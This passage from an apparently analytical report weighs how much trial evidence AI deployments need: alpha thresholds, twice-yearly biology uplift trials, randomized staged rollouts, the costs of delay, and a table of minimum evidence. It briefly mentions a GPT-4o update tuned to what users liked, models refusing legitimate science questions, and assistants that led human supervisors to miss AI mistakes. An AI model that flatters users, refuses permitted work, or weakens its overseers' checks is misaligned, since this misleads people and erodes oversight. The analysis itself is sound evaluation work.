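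The reviews also lack a control group. They can show whether physicians agree with the system's prescriptions, but not how the system compares with an ordinary visit in improving patients' skin or catching other conditions. To find out, Utah could randomly assign some willing patients to see a doctor instead. The organizers of a pilot like this should also decide in advance how many errors would keep it from moving to the next stage or send it back to the previous one.

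### Stricter thresholds, regular trials and staged releases

Kelly and colleagues favor an alpha of 0.5%. If the assistant had a 20% chance of helping before the trial, and the trial had 80% power, one significant result at that alpha would raise the chance to 98.8%. That would justify deploying the assistant even if the possible loss were 80 times the gain.

A stricter alpha requires more participants, which would be excessive for a writing aid that an office can cancel, and a misuse trial should use a looser alpha. A stricter alpha also doesn't reduce bias. Setting alpha according to the stakes makes more sense than using one value for every claim.

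METR's February 2026 post about the biology trial proposes running large trials about twice a year, alongside the benchmarks that companies run on every model. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the biology trial was running. Benchmarks alone could rule out some dangers when AI did worse than experts, but models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks. Regular trials could show what a given benchmark score means for real people.

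The biology trial's $1.9 million price is not outrageous, since it falls between the post's figures for two well-known biology benchmarks, $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Two such trials a year would cost about $3.8 million, which AI companies could share or government institutes could pay. According to the post, skilled staff are harder to find than money, especially people who can organize a large study.

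It also says that adding another model to a trial is straightforward, which is true if everyone in the AI group can use all the models, as in the biology trial. But estimating each model's separate effect would require another group for each model, with several hundred people per group to detect a doubling of the success rate. With two trials a year, researchers would also take a long time to learn how well benchmark scores predict trial results.

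The proposal applies only where companies can at least partly undo a release. If a company runs a model on its own computers, it can tighten the safeguards if a trial gives worrying results. It can't do this once people have downloaded the model's weights, so the trial needs to come before that kind of release.

Releasing an assistant in stages, to customers chosen at random, can limit harm and also provide good evidence. Suppose a company with 10,000 customers first gives the assistant to 1,000 of them. Comparing those customers with the other 9,000 is as precise as a trial with 1,800 people in each group, which is enough to detect an effect of less than 0.1 standard deviations. Only a tenth of the customers are exposed to any harm the assistant causes during the comparison.

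Many staged releases don't assign access at random. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced two versions of the same model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. This arrangement limits misuse without requiring proof that the model is dangerous. But it doesn't measure how much the model helps, because the organizations that get Mythos differ from everyone else.

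Even a randomized rollout would not have prevented OpenAI's GPT-4o mistake if it had measured only whether users liked the update. Rollouts need to measure outcomes such as the share of answers that are correct or the errors that reach customers, and to run long enough for slower effects to appear.

Monitoring after release can catch rarer problems and those that a new version introduces. It works best when faults are visible and easy to correct. It is a poor safeguard against misuse, since successful attackers won't report what they did, and against weak supervision, since the faults that supervisors missed may go unnoticed.

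### The costs of waiting

Requiring trials can keep good tools from people who need them. If AI Consult really cuts treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%, a clinic network that sees 50,000 patients a month would have 250 avoidable failures for each month it waits to adopt the tool. Clinicians working without AI make many mistakes too. Trials are also slow, and even a small pilot in a real biology laboratory can take months to plan and run, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025).

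This is a strong argument against requiring a full trial for every release, but a weaker one against randomized rollouts, which give some people the tool immediately and leave the rest no worse off than if everyone had waited. If a tool might do harm, the calculation also has to include the harm that waiting prevents. Companies don't need to repeat a large trial for every minor update, though they should check that the update hasn't changed the behavior that produced the benefit.

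Requiring trials can also delay protection. If a company waits to build safeguards until it has proof that its model helps people make weapons, it may have none ready when the proof arrives. The METR post therefore advises companies to build and test safeguards in advance, and to decide which trial results would make them mandatory. Some safeguards probably took months to develop, and early use lets companies reduce how many legitimate scientific questions their models refuse.

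Those refusals are a drawback, so precautions shouldn't be permanent just because nobody has proved them unnecessary. Paskov and colleagues warn that weak studies can lead to unnecessarily burdensome rules as well as false confidence. A company or regulator can address both risks by keeping the safeguards for now, setting a date to review them, and funding a trial large enough to show whether they can be relaxed.

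Waiting for a perfect trial can also delay protective tools, such as a critic that might catch faults in AI-written code. Adding the critic to existing reviews is a reasonable compromise if the company keeps checking how many faults its engineers find. The critic could make the engineers' own reviews less effective, since some assistants in experiments on supervision led people to correct fewer of the AI's mistakes.

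### Minimum evidence for different decisions

The table is this report's own synthesis, not a published standard. It assumes the studies measure the right outcome and have a fair comparison group.

| Decision | Main cost of a mistake | Minimum evidence beforehand | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try a writing aid that the office can cancel | A few months' fees | A few staff testing it on ordinary work, with a check on quality | Measure time and errors before renewing |
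| Buy an assistant for a whole company on a long contract, or advertise that it saves time | Years of fees, or misled customers | One randomized trial or rollout with similar people and tasks, large enough to detect the break-even saving | Repeat the measurement after major updates |
| Add a clinical tool while clinicians still decide | Distraction and occasional bad advice | One randomized trial with blind ratings of decisions, plus a search for harms | Track patients' outcomes and ignored warnings |
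| Let a clinical tool replace a human check | Injured patients | Two trials with different designs, or one very large trial plus other strong evidence, measuring patients' outcomes | Expand in stages, with limits on errors fixed in advance |
| Rely on an assistant to supervise AI | The same fault missed in every review | Independent trials with the real supervisors, including faults that the assistant itself misses, and a separate safeguard | Keep testing with planted faults, and retest when either AI changes |
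| Release a model without misuse safeguards because it gives no dangerous help | Severe harm to the public, possibly irreversible | Trials covering several routes to harm, with confidence intervals that exclude any dangerous effect | Be ready to restore the safeguards; if the release can't be undone, demand more evidence first |
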